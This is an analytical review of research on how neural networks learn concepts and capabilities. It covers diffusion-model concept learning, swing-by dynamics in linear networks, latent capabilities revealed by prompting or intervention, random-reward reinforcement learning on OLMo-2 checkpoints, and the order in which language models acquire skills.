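Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, trained neural networks on clusters built by merging smaller ones. They gave every merger a random hidden value and trained the network to predict a scaled sum of the values attached to each point from the point's 100 coordinates alone. On a single cluster of 200,000 points, the network and nearest-neighbour prediction each explained 94% of the variation, while a linear method explained 51%. Simple linear readouts also recovered the hidden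 values more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw coordinates, especially for the finer divisions. This shows that the network represents the hierarchy in an accessible form, but not that it uses those representations. The experiment examined only finished networks, so it doesn't show when the representations appeared.

### Which quantity crosses a threshold?

| Theory | What changes with scale | Threshold |
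|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | Distinct pairs of entity and property seen in training | About √(EK) pairs in a class with E entities and K properties |
| Arora and Goyal | Excess loss | None |
| Nayak and Varshney | Average number of links per skill at each level | One link per skill |
| Brill | Number of clusters learned, and detail within them | None during training; the link probability has one, but the task fixes it |

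Only two of these theories predict a sudden capability, and they have to be tested differently. For the artificial language, one can count pairs in the training data, while for Nayak and Varshney one has to know which skills a model can combine. Their theory predicts something that can be checked without access to the model's internals. Random pairs of skills should succeed at a rate of about g² and random groups of four at about g⁴, so the success rate on groups of four should be roughly the square of the rate on pairs. A model that succeeds on 64% of pairs should succeed on about 41% of groups of four. If it had to learn every pair separately, and a group of four worked only when all six of its pairs did, it would succeed on about 7%. A test like Skill-Mix could measure these rates, although fitting four skills into a few sentences is harder than fitting two, even for a model that can combine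 them.

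## What decides the order in which a model learns concepts?

The graph models treat skills at the same level as interchangeable, so they can't predict which of two concepts a model will learn first. In the experiments of Okawa and colleagues, the model learned colour last, although blue was no rarer than small or triangular. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) attribute such orders to how strongly each concept affects the pictures. On their account, the more different red and blue look, the earlier a model learns colour.

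### Concept space and concept signal

Suppose a program turns a list of numbers z = (z₁, z₂, …) into a picture G(z), with one number for each concept, such as colour or size. The concept space is the set of all such lists and has one axis per concept. Park and colleagues assume that the program picks each number independently and that no two lists give the same picture.

A model has a position in this space for each request. If the request is for small blue circles, the researchers generate pictures and average the probabilities that a classifier assigns to "blue" and "small". A model that always draws small red circles instead is at 0 on the colour axis and 1 on the size axis. The correct position is (1, 1). The positions at successive checkpoints form a path.

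The concept signal measures how sensitive the picture is to concept i:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Diffusion models learn by reducing squared error over pixels. A model that ignores colour makes a larger error when red and blue are further apart, so a model should learn a concept faster when that concept changes pixel values more.

To test this, Park and colleagues generated 2,048 pictures for each combination of size and colour, each showing one circle at a random position on a 32-by-32-pixel canvas. They trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out the small blue ones. They defined a concept's learning speed as 1 divided by the number of training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on that concept for the held-out combination. The model learned colour faster when they increased the contrast between red and blue, and learned size faster when they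 increased the difference between large and small.

The experiment varied the distance between the two training colours, which the formula doesn't quite describe. The prompt gives the circle's size and its red, green and blue intensities. Raising an intensity by a fixed amount changes the picture equally whether the two colours are vivid or dull, so the formula's derivative stays the same. In the experiment, "signal" means the difference between the pictures at a concept's two values.

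In a strong-contrast setting, the prompts for red and blue were centred on (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In a weak-contrast setting, they were centred on (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The weaker contrast made both the prompts and the pictures more alike, so the model may have learned colour slowly partly because the prompts were harder to tell apart. Labelling the colours 0 and 1, as Okawa and colleagues did, and varying only the pictures would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the prompts.

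### A wrong answer, then a sharp turn

When asked for a small blue circle, the model at first drew something close to one of its training combinations. It drew small red circles if size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour did. Park and colleagues call this "concept memorization". Later in training, its outputs turned sharply towards the right answer. When one signal was much stronger than the other, the outputs came very close to the wrong combination and turned late. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the turn happened. At about the time of the turn, interventions other than ordinary prompting began to produce small blue circles.

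The results on photographs were weaker. Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA faces of smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, then asked it for smiling women. The path first headed towards unsmiling women and then turned. The main text says the model learned to generalise, but the appendix reports that the model had not fully done so after two million steps. The researchers also could not compute the concept signals, because nobody knows the process that generates photographs of faces.

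To reproduce the paths, Park and colleagues describe the model's position as a point rolling downhill on an energy function L. With z₁ for colour and z₂ for size, and colour the stronger concept, the function for a small blue circle is

L = (1/2a)(1 − z₁)² + (a/2)(d(t) − z₂)²

d(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t̂)))

(The printed formula swaps the cases for stronger colour and stronger size, which contradicts the starting targets given in the text.) The colour coordinate moves towards 1 from the start. The size coordinate moves towards d(t), which stays near 0 until about time t̂ and then rises to 1. The point therefore moves towards the large blue circle first and later turns towards the small one.

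The simulated paths look like the real ones, but Park and colleagues built the turn into the simulation. They deliberately chose an incorrect initial target to match the observed bias, and t̂ is by definition the time at which the model learns the weaker concept. They also chose the S-shaped switch between targets, and they say that a depends on the difference between the signals without giving a formula. The observed paths support their conclusion that learning divides into two stages, but the energy function adds no evidence for it, because its target moves exactly once whatever the network does.

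### The yellow strawberry

Image captions often leave out obvious details. Few people write "red strawberry", so a model may learn that "strawberry" implies red. Park and colleagues describe a leading image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

They reproduced the problem by training a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then testing it on blue triangles. They removed the colour from a chosen share of the training prompts for red triangles but kept the test prompts complete. As that share grew, the model took longer to reach 80% accuracy, and the triangles it drew shifted from blue through purple to red. When all the red-triangle prompts lacked the colour, it drew only red triangles.

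Another energy function describes this result:

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

Here z₁ is colour, z₂ is shape, α is the percentage of prompts without the colour, and s is 0.01. The formula also assumes that the target for colour moves from blue to red in proportion to α. If so, every run with α at 50% should end halfway between the two colours. But after 2,000 steps, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five such runs and worked in the other two. The formula may describe the average over runs better than any single run.

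Dropping even a few labels during training can stop a model from generalising to unseen combinations of concepts. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured shapes with three attributes and dropped each label 10% of the time. The models then failed on several unseen combinations, although the test prompts were complete. Generalisation also became less stable when a label gave only a category, such as "red", instead of the exact hue. Captions written by people also leave out attributes and use broad categories. Dropping only 10% of labels may have been enough to cause failures because Farid and colleagues removed labels from every combination, while Park and colleagues removed one label from one combination.

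A missing label can delay learning or make it impossible, depending on whether the remaining data still distinguish the correct rule from the alternatives. If every prompt for a red triangle omits the colour, the training pictures fit the rule that the colour label sets the colour and the rule that triangles are always red equally well. More training on the same pictures can't show which rule is correct.

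Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives an exact condition for this kind of ambiguity in a simpler setting. The networks place entities at points in space and represent each relation as a fixed step from one point to another. They must learn that one relation, z, is equivalent to step x followed by step y. When the training facts did not determine this, accuracy on unseen cases stayed between 3% and 11%, depending on the number of layers, through 2,000 further passes over the data. Adding a single fact that joined the two ends of a known path raised accuracy to 77% in one-layer networks and to 100% in networks with two or three layers. As in percolation, one link made many inferences possible, but here accuracy rose suddenly because the data now determined how z relates to x and y.

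### Deriving the path from the training process

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, by Yang, Park and colleagues, uses an abstract task in which a network must return a list of numbers unchanged. Doing this perfectly corresponds to an ideal image generator, whose pictures a classifier would label exactly as the user requested. The training examples form one cluster per concept, and cluster k lies at distance μₖ along its own axis, with spread vₖ. The test point combines all the concepts. With two concepts, the network trains near (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂) and is tested at (μ₁, μ₂). The distance μₖ represents the concept signal.

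A one-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W. If W starts near zero, its output for concept k at the test point is approximately

μₖ(1 − exp(−aₖt)), with aₖ = vₖ² + μₖ²/s

where s is the number of clusters. The network learns a concept faster if its signal is stronger or its examples are more varied. If the spread grows in step with the signal, as in the circle experiments, doubling the signal should quadruple the speed. Park and colleagues report that speed rises with contrast, but they don't test this square law.

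The formula explains the order of learning, but the path it predicts bends gently rather than turning sharply. If one signal is twice the other and the spread is small, the network has already learned a third of the weaker concept by the time it has learned 80% of the stronger one.

A second layer changes this. Yang and colleagues study the network f(x) = UUᵀx, whose overall matrix is W = UUᵀ. For two concepts, with concept 1 the stronger, their general equation reduces to

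dw₁₁/dt = 2a₁w₁₁(1 − w₁₁) − (a₁ + a₂)w₁₂²

dw₂₂/dt = 2a₂w₂₂(1 − w₂₂) − (a₁ + a₂)w₁₂²

dw₁₂/dt = w₁₂ [(a₁ + a₂) − ½(3a₁ + a₂)w₁₁ − ½(a₁ + 3a₂)w₂₂]

The entries w₁₁ and w₂₂ carry each concept from input to output and should end at 1. The entry w₁₂ leaks each concept into the other's output and should end at 0. At the test point, the output for the weaker concept is w₁₂μ₁ + w₂₂μ₂. The error there can fall, rise and fall again as follows:

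1. All three entries start tiny and grow exponentially. The leak grows at rate a₁ + a₂, faster than w₂₂, which grows at 2a₂. If the leak happens to start positive, it pushes the weaker output in the right direction. The error falls even though the network has barely begun to learn the weaker concept.
2. The entry w₁₁ grows fastest and approaches 1. Once it passes 2(a₁ + a₂)/(3a₁ + a₂), the bracket in the last equation becomes negative and the leak shrinks. Training removes the leak because, in the training data, examples of the stronger concept have a value near 0 for the weaker one.
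3. The weaker output drops back while w₂₂ is still small. The error rises, and the path returns towards the training cluster of the stronger concept.
4. The entry w₂₂ finally takes off. The path turns towards the test point and the error falls for good.

The figures below come from solving the three equations numerically and do not appear in the paper. The calculation uses μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 and negligible spread, starting from w₁₁ = w₂₂ = 0.01 and w₁₂ = 0.008.

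| Time | Stronger concept, share of target | Leak w₁₂ | Weaker concept, share of target | Squared error at the test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

In this example the error rises only slightly, but the path has a clear corner. The network has almost finished learning the stronger concept while its output for the weaker one is still below 20%.

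The derivation therefore explains what Park and colleagues had to assume. The training target stays fixed, and the signals, spreads and starting weights determine both the early bias towards one training combination and the time of the turn. The turn is sharp because the learning of each concept follows an S-shaped curve, and small starting weights lengthen the flat part of the weaker concept's curve. The derivation also explains how a model can appear to generalise early for the wrong reason, which the energy function cannot show.

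It also predicts that some runs will fail permanently. If the leak starts too large, or the signals are too similar, the terms with w₁₂² can push w₂₂ to zero before it grows, and the network never learns the weaker concept. Some of Park and colleagues' runs never produced small blue circles from ordinary prompts. But other interventions did produce them in those runs, so this kind of failure probably isn't the reason.

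Earlier theoretical work on linear networks also found reversals of this sort. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), which studies accuracy that falls and recovers when training starts from very small weights, cites 2019 work on "illusory correlations". In that work, a network's predicted link between an item and a property first strengthened and later reversed, because the network learned different parts of the data at different speeds.

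### How far does the derivation hold?

The error does not always rise. The proofs require small starting weights of similar size and clearly different signals. In experiments with 64-dimensional data, the error flattened for a while but did not rise. Yang and colleagues explain that with ordinary random starting weights, the leaks are much smaller relative to the diagonal entries when there are many dimensions.

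The diffusion models learned from the circles, with red and blue differing by 0.2 to 0.7. Averaged over five runs, the path for the small blue circle bent towards the stronger concept before reaching the right answer, and the error rose for a while. The bend matches the theory, but the rise in error could have another cause. Early pictures are poorly formed, so a classifier may place them between red and blue. When the model then starts drawing clear red circles, the error goes up even without a leak. Measuring how strongly the size prompt affects the colour would test for a leak more directly.

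The order also depends on the type of network. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, derive a similar rule for simplified diffusion models. The time needed to learn a pattern of variation is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a model learns coarse structure long before fine detail. Their experiments confirmed the rule in networks whose layers connect every pixel to every other, but convolutional networks, which process small patches, learned many patterns at nearly the same time. Both Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used convolutional networks and still found that contrast controls the order. The rule for pixel patterns can't fully explain that result, and how the network learns to use its prompts may matter more.

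Extra layers do not always spread concepts further apart in time. Rydel trained networks on 16 relational rules, each with a different amount of supporting evidence. The slowest rule took 5.4 times as long as the fastest in one-layer networks, 2.0 times as long with two layers and 1.2 times with three. The theory predicted when each rule would appear to within 25 passes over the data in at least 98.8% of cases, without fitting anything to the learning curves. The predictions start from each network's own initial weights and follow an averaged version of its training equations, so this accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds. The results still show that in linear networks the order follows from the structure of the data and the starting point.

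Farid and colleagues found that the way images are encoded can change how abruptly a model appears to learn. A diffusion model improved gradually on unseen combinations of concepts when the images were compressed into continuous codes, and more abruptly when the codes came from a fixed list, although it ended at about the same level. The concepts were the same in both cases, so concept signal alone doesn't determine how steep the learning curve is. The final result depended more on what the model had to predict than on the encoding. MaskGIT, an image model that predicts discrete tokens much as a language model does, did far worse on unseen combinations than models that predict continuous values.

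Whether a model generalises also depends on how many combinations it trains on. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of pictures at about 15,000 and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. Accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Adding pictures of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. For some pairs of concepts, even broad coverage was not enough. Models trained on three quarters of the combinations of shape and number drew the right shape in only 10% of unseen cases, mostly because the objects touched and merged. Treating concepts as separate axes leaves out this problem, since drawing several triangles also requires keeping them apart.

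In data with several levels of structure, the order may depend on how far apart the related parts are. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found that models learn rules by grouping features that occur in similar contexts, and that rules involving larger contexts require more examples (*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*). With more training or more data, the texts and images the models generated became coherent over longer distances. Concept signal measures the effect of one concept at a time, so it doesn't capture this dependence on distance.

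Measuring concept signal in ordinary text would require knowing how the text would differ if one concept changed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses a related measure that can be computed from the model, the sensitivity of the next-token loss to the activation directions that represent a concept. Across tasks, this sensitivity commonly shifted before the largest improvement in how well the concept could be read from the activations. The measure can track a concept during training, but it can't predict the order in which concepts are learned from the data alone, because it depends on what the network has already learned.

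## Can a model have a capability that ordinary prompts do not reveal?

Some of the diffusion models that Park and colleagues trained never learned to draw a small blue circle on request, but all of them drew one when the researchers exaggerated the colour in the prompt or altered the model's internal encoding of it. Park and colleagues conclude that the models had the capability but ordinary prompts did not elicit it.

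Park and colleagues borrow cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who speaks only one of their languages at work is still competent in both. Park and colleagues see the same gap in language models, which did badly on several BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This is a less clear-cut example of a hidden ability, because writing out intermediate steps also gives a model more computation. The transformers that Ramesh and colleagues trained on chains of functions could not manage new chains without writing out the steps.

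### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues tested saved checkpoints from five independent runs of their circle experiment, which left small blue circles out of the training data. Red and blue were close together in colour, so the models at first drew small red circles instead. At each checkpoint, the researchers tried three methods:

- an ordinary prompt, with red, green and blue intensities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6);
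- an exaggerated prompt, for which they tried five colours, from the ordinary one to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and kept the best score;
- a latent intervention on the vector h that the model computes from the prompt.

The latent intervention replaces h with

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

where h_blue is the part of h that points in the direction of a strongly blue prompt, and h_large is the corresponding part for large size. The researchers tried four values of α and four of β, which makes sixteen settings.

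Ordinary prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps in some runs but never worked in others. The exaggerated prompts and the latent intervention worked in all five runs, but began working only at about step 6,000, when the models' outputs also turned sharply away from small red circles. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, also helped only after this turn.

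Missing labels produced a similar gap. In the runs where half the prompts for red triangles left out the colour, exaggerated prompts for blue triangles reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in most runs after about 2,000.

The gap between ordinary prompts and latent interventions was widest for photographs of faces. Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA pictures of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then prompted it for women with hats. Throughout the 2 million training steps, ordinary prompts produced pictures close to those of women without hats. With latent interventions, accuracy began to rise at about 500,000 steps.

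### Does the argument go through?

The argument for a hidden capability has five steps:

1. A model has a capability if it can produce the right output, whatever method one uses to ask for it.
2. From about step 6,000, exaggerated prompts and latent interventions produce small blue circles in every run.
3. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so the model must already contain what it needs.
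4. The same methods fail before step 6,000, so they cannot produce the circles by themselves.
5. The model therefore acquires the capability at about step 6,000, and ordinary prompts reveal it some 2,000 steps later or not at all.

The third step leaves out the researchers' contribution. They decide to strengthen the blue part of the encoding and try several strengths. For the exaggerated prompts, they report whichever of the five colours scored best. One of those five is the ordinary prompt, so apart from sampling noise this method can't do worse than ordinary prompting.

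Exaggerated prompts may also work simply by amplifying a weak response. Suppose the model has learned only a weak response to colour in small circles, so that an ordinary blue prompt moves the output a fifth of the way from red to blue. A classifier would still label the circle red. The most extreme of the five prompts is 2.75 times as far from red as the ordinary one, measured along the line from red to blue, so it could push the colour past halfway.

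The two-layer linear network in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* behaves in this way. If one concept has twice the signal of the other, as in the numerical example above, the weaker concept gets halfway to its target at time 5.6 with the ordinary input and at time 4.0 with an input 2.75 times as strong. These times come from solving the network's equations and are in neither paper. The network's response to the weaker concept grows smoothly throughout, including at time 4.0. So exaggerated prompts can start working considerably earlier than ordinary ones even if the model has no separate stage of learning to read its prompts.

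The latent intervention is also a form of exaggeration. Since h_blue is part of h, adding four times h_blue makes the blue part of the encoding five times as strong. Park and colleagues treat the agreement between their methods as a sign that the model changed suddenly at step 6,000. The agreement would be stronger evidence of this if the methods were less alike.

But a weak response doesn't explain the real runs in which ordinary prompts never worked. In the linear network, a response that has taken off keeps growing until it is complete, so ordinary prompts should eventually work in every run.

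A transplant experiment gives better evidence for a separate stage. Park and colleagues moved the module that encodes prompts from the final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints of the same run, much as Baherwani and colleagues moved attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked from about the same step as the other methods, so the part of the network that draws the picture was apparently ready before the part that encodes the prompt. In other runs, the transplant didn't help. The transplanted module has also had thousands more steps of training than the rest of the network, so the experiment can show which part lagged behind but not what the earlier checkpoint could do as a whole.

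The failures before step 6,000 support the fourth step of the argument. They show that adding blue to the encoding doesn't make just any network produce small blue circles, so training must have contributed something by step 6,000. But they don't show that the capability was absent until then. The latent intervention builds its blue direction with the checkpoint's own encoding module, so a poor encoding could make the intervention fail even if the rest of the network were ready. Park and colleagues write that no protocol can produce the desired outputs before the transition, but that claim is too strong because they tested only a handful of related protocols.

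### What should count as having a capability?

If any intervention can count as revealing a capability, every model has every capability. For example, a researcher could overwrite the last activations of an untrained network with a finished picture of a small blue circle, and by the first step of the argument, the network would have the ability to draw it.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a stricter definition for language models. A capability is present only if average performance over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It is latent if prompting or steering (a kind of latent intervention) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By this standard, the small blue circle was latent at step 6,000 and became present later in some runs. "Latent" is still difficult to define strictly, because it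 depends on what kinds of steering are allowed.

Several controls would make those rules stricter:

- Choose the direction and strength of the intervention on some combinations and seeds, then report results on others.
- Compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length.
- Check that the rest of the prompt still has its usual effect, so that strengthening blue in a prompt for a large circle gives a large blue circle.
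- Apply the same intervention to models that had no opportunity to learn the capability.

The last control is the most important because it measures how often the intervention succeeds without the capability. For the circles, one could remove the colour from every training prompt for a small red circle. The data would then fit the rule that small circles are always red. If the usual interventions produced small blue circles just as early, their success would be poor evidence that training had taught the model to combine small and blue.

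Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used controls of this kind to measure how often forecasts of capabilities raised false alarms. Howe forecast when capabilities would appear in individual runs of small models and built 33 models in which they could not form, some by removing training data and others by changing the architecture. Howe argues that any monitoring of capabilities needs such controls and that no public collection of models provides them. The work also gives a reason not to rely on internal signs alone, since a checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2 after 1 billion training tokens already contained a known internal precursor of a capability but not the capability itself.

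### Rewards that cannot teach the answers

Researchers often look for hidden capabilities in language models by training a model briefly and seeing whether its score jumps. Because training changes the parameters, it is harder to tell whether the training revealed a capability or created it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can score the same beforehand, and that further training can raise both scores. One way around this problem is to use training that contains no information about which answers are right.

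In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. At each step, the model wrote four answers to an arithmetic word problem. In one condition the researchers rewarded correct answers, and in the other a coin flip decided each reward. After 500 steps, they tested the model on 200 problems it had not trained on.

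| Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion tokens, end of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

Pre-training uses mostly web text, and mid-training is a shorter period of training on selected material, which here includes school mathematics. Mao and colleagues describe three stages. At first the model is "dormant", and even correct rewards barely help. Later it is "receptive", and correct rewards work well but random ones don't. During mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", and some runs improve greatly even with random rewards. At the checkpoint in the last row, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

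Training with random rewards serves as a control because rewards that don't depend on the right answers can't teach them to the model. Mao and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical training runs with identical random draws but different answer keys. The key never affects a reward, so both runs produce the same outputs, rewards and changes to the model at every step. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts and chance.

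For any four answers, each pattern of coin flips is as likely as its opposite, which would push the parameters the opposite way. The average push from the rewards is therefore zero, but such training can still help because the parameters drift at random. If a small change in the parameters is enough to produce useful behaviour, some runs will drift into it, and others may lose useful behaviour they already had.

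The prompts could still teach the model something, so the researchers also varied them. In 32 runs from the end of mid-training, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced each problem with random tokens. Four runs gained more than ten points, and the best went from about 20% to 68.5%, even though these runs had no problems to practise on and no feedback about their answers. When the researchers removed the instruction as well, none of 32 runs gained that much. But the difference between four successes and none is not statistically significant, and the average score in the runs with the instruction fell to 17.5%. The instruction did clearly make large changes in both directions more common.

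### How solid is the third stage?

Mao and colleagues tested twelve mid-training checkpoints. Random rewards raised the average score by more than ten points at only three of them, and lowered it by about seven at the final checkpoint. Averaging their published scores over all twelve gives a gain of 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pre-training. But 15 of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pre-training. So mid-training made large gains possible without making random rewards more helpful on average. Because individual runs vary so much, and picking the best one requires the answer key, the best of several runs is weak evidence about a checkpoint.

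The scores also depend on which part of the output is scored. At the end of pre-training, the model often answered a problem and then invented another, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next question, this checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Much of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering. If the trained models' average of 82% is the same under both scoring rules, the gain in arithmetic was about 40 points.

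The change of rule also complicates the evidence for the third stage. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. By the original rule, the mid-training checkpoint gained more, which they take to show that the difference lies in the model and not in the training material. By the alternative rule, the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to an average of 38 to 39%, while the pre-training checkpoint fell from 41.5% to between 21% and 29%.

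Random rewards thus brought the mid-training model to roughly the level at which its predecessor had started. The rewards may have weakened an answering habit that the model picked up in mid-training, rather than revealed arithmetic ability that had been inaccessible. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably. They have not validated the alternative rule, so neither set of scores can be taken as a measure of arithmetic alone.

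### Predicting onset by fine-tuning smaller models

If brief finetuning makes a capability appear earlier, it might also help predict when the capability will appear without finetuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU and CommonsenseQA (general knowledge and common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CoLA (grammar). On all four, models score near chance until their pre-training loss falls low enough.

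Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own kind of question moved the onset to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues describe performance as

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score before onset, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

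E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C are fitted to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary test prompt gives a prediction of the onset without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the smallest model, all of which scored near chance with ordinary prompts, and checked it against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. When they left out the most advanced checkpoints, they could still predict the onset from models trained with about a quarter of the computation that it requires on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks. The predictions failed when they left out more checkpoints. On MMLU, leaving out the last three raised the error from 0.04 to 0.66.

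These tests used onsets that had already happened. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for a hard programming benchmark on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that the onset would come at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a larger model on the same data.

Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning moves the onset, and the method doesn't depend on the answer. Fine-tuning may bring out something the model already has, or it may speed up a change that would otherwise come later. In one experiment that bears on this question, they found that the onset on MMLU didn't move when they added worked examples to the prompt or put eight learned vectors in front of it. It did move when they changed the weights, even when the change to each weight matrix had rank 1, meaning that it was the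 product of a single column and a single row.

A better prompt was enough for the small blue circle, but none of the prompts that Snell and colleagues tried was enough for MMLU. A rank-1 change to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns still sets thousands of numbers, and the fine-tuning data contained the right answers, so the success of rank-1 changes doesn't show that the model was missing very little.

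### Revealed, or quickly taught?

The rescored OLMo-2 checkpoint is the clearest case of a capability that a standard test missed. Scored by the alternative rule, the model could already solve about 40% of the problems at the end of pre-training, with no change to the model or the prompt. As in the image finding, the first measurement understated what the model could do, but here the error was in how the output was read, whereas the image models actually drew the wrong picture.

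Training with random rewards is the method most similar to the one used in the image experiments. Like a latent intervention, it gives the model no worked answers and fails at earlier checkpoints. But it changes the model's parameters, works in only some runs and often does harm, whereas Park and colleagues' interventions worked in every run, starting at about the same training step.

The gains from correct rewards and from fine-tuning show only that a model can learn a capability quickly. How quickly it can learn may change while its ordinary score stays the same. OLMo-2 scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems after 462 billion tokens and after 839 billion. When it was then trained with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. Something relevant had changed in the model between the two checkpoints, but it could have been partial knowledge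 that made the rest easier to learn.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this reading with models whose pre-training data the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning helped most when pre-training had included some difficult problems but not many. In that case it added more than 22 points on problems longer than those in pre-training, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. When pre-training had covered much of the material, reinforcement learning added little. We would therefore expect a large gain from a model that has learned part of a skill, so such a gain doesn't show that the model had the whole skill before reinforcement learning.

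How early a capability becomes teachable also depends on the training procedure. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after 4 billion tokens of pre-training. OLMo-2, with seven times as many parameters, barely improved on simpler template problems after 34 billion tokens. The two studies used different pre-training data and different reinforcement learning, so a capability can only be called dormant under a particular procedure. Results this early also depend on the random seed. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some seeds never improved, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

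The difference between a latent capability and one that is just quick to teach may not matter much for misuse, since people with little data or computing power could gain a dangerous capability either way. The difference does matter for the claim that capabilities form suddenly before prompts reveal them. To repeat the image test in language models, researchers could apply one fixed latent intervention to successive checkpoints of several training runs. If Park and colleagues are right about models in general, the intervention should start working at about the same point in every run, before ordinary prompts do, and should keep failing in models that never had the chance to learn the capability.

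## Do language models gain skills in the order and at the moments the toy models suggest?

If a composite skill depends on its parts, a language model should master the parts first. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on public checkpoints of language models and found the expected order in most cases. Timing fits the toy models less well, because the same capability can appear at different points in training in runs that differ only in random seed.

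### Parts before wholes

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counts only if it matches exactly. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints of each from at most the first trillion tokens of training. (Their main table of correlations includes a tenth model.)

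The researchers dated the onset of a task to the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. They ranked the tasks by onset in each model and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changing the case of letters, then plurals and verb endings, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late or never.

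This agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated onset by a share of each model's own best score, it fell sharply. These figures are for the nine models:

| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Mean rank correlation | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 and 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, kept up for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 and 0.96 |
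| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 and 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 and 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without doing the task well. This is plausible, but fixed thresholds are also biased. All the tasks a model never masters tie for last place in its ranking, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks will agree on much of the order even if they learn the other tasks at different times. The figure of 0.81 therefore partly reflects which tasks are hard.

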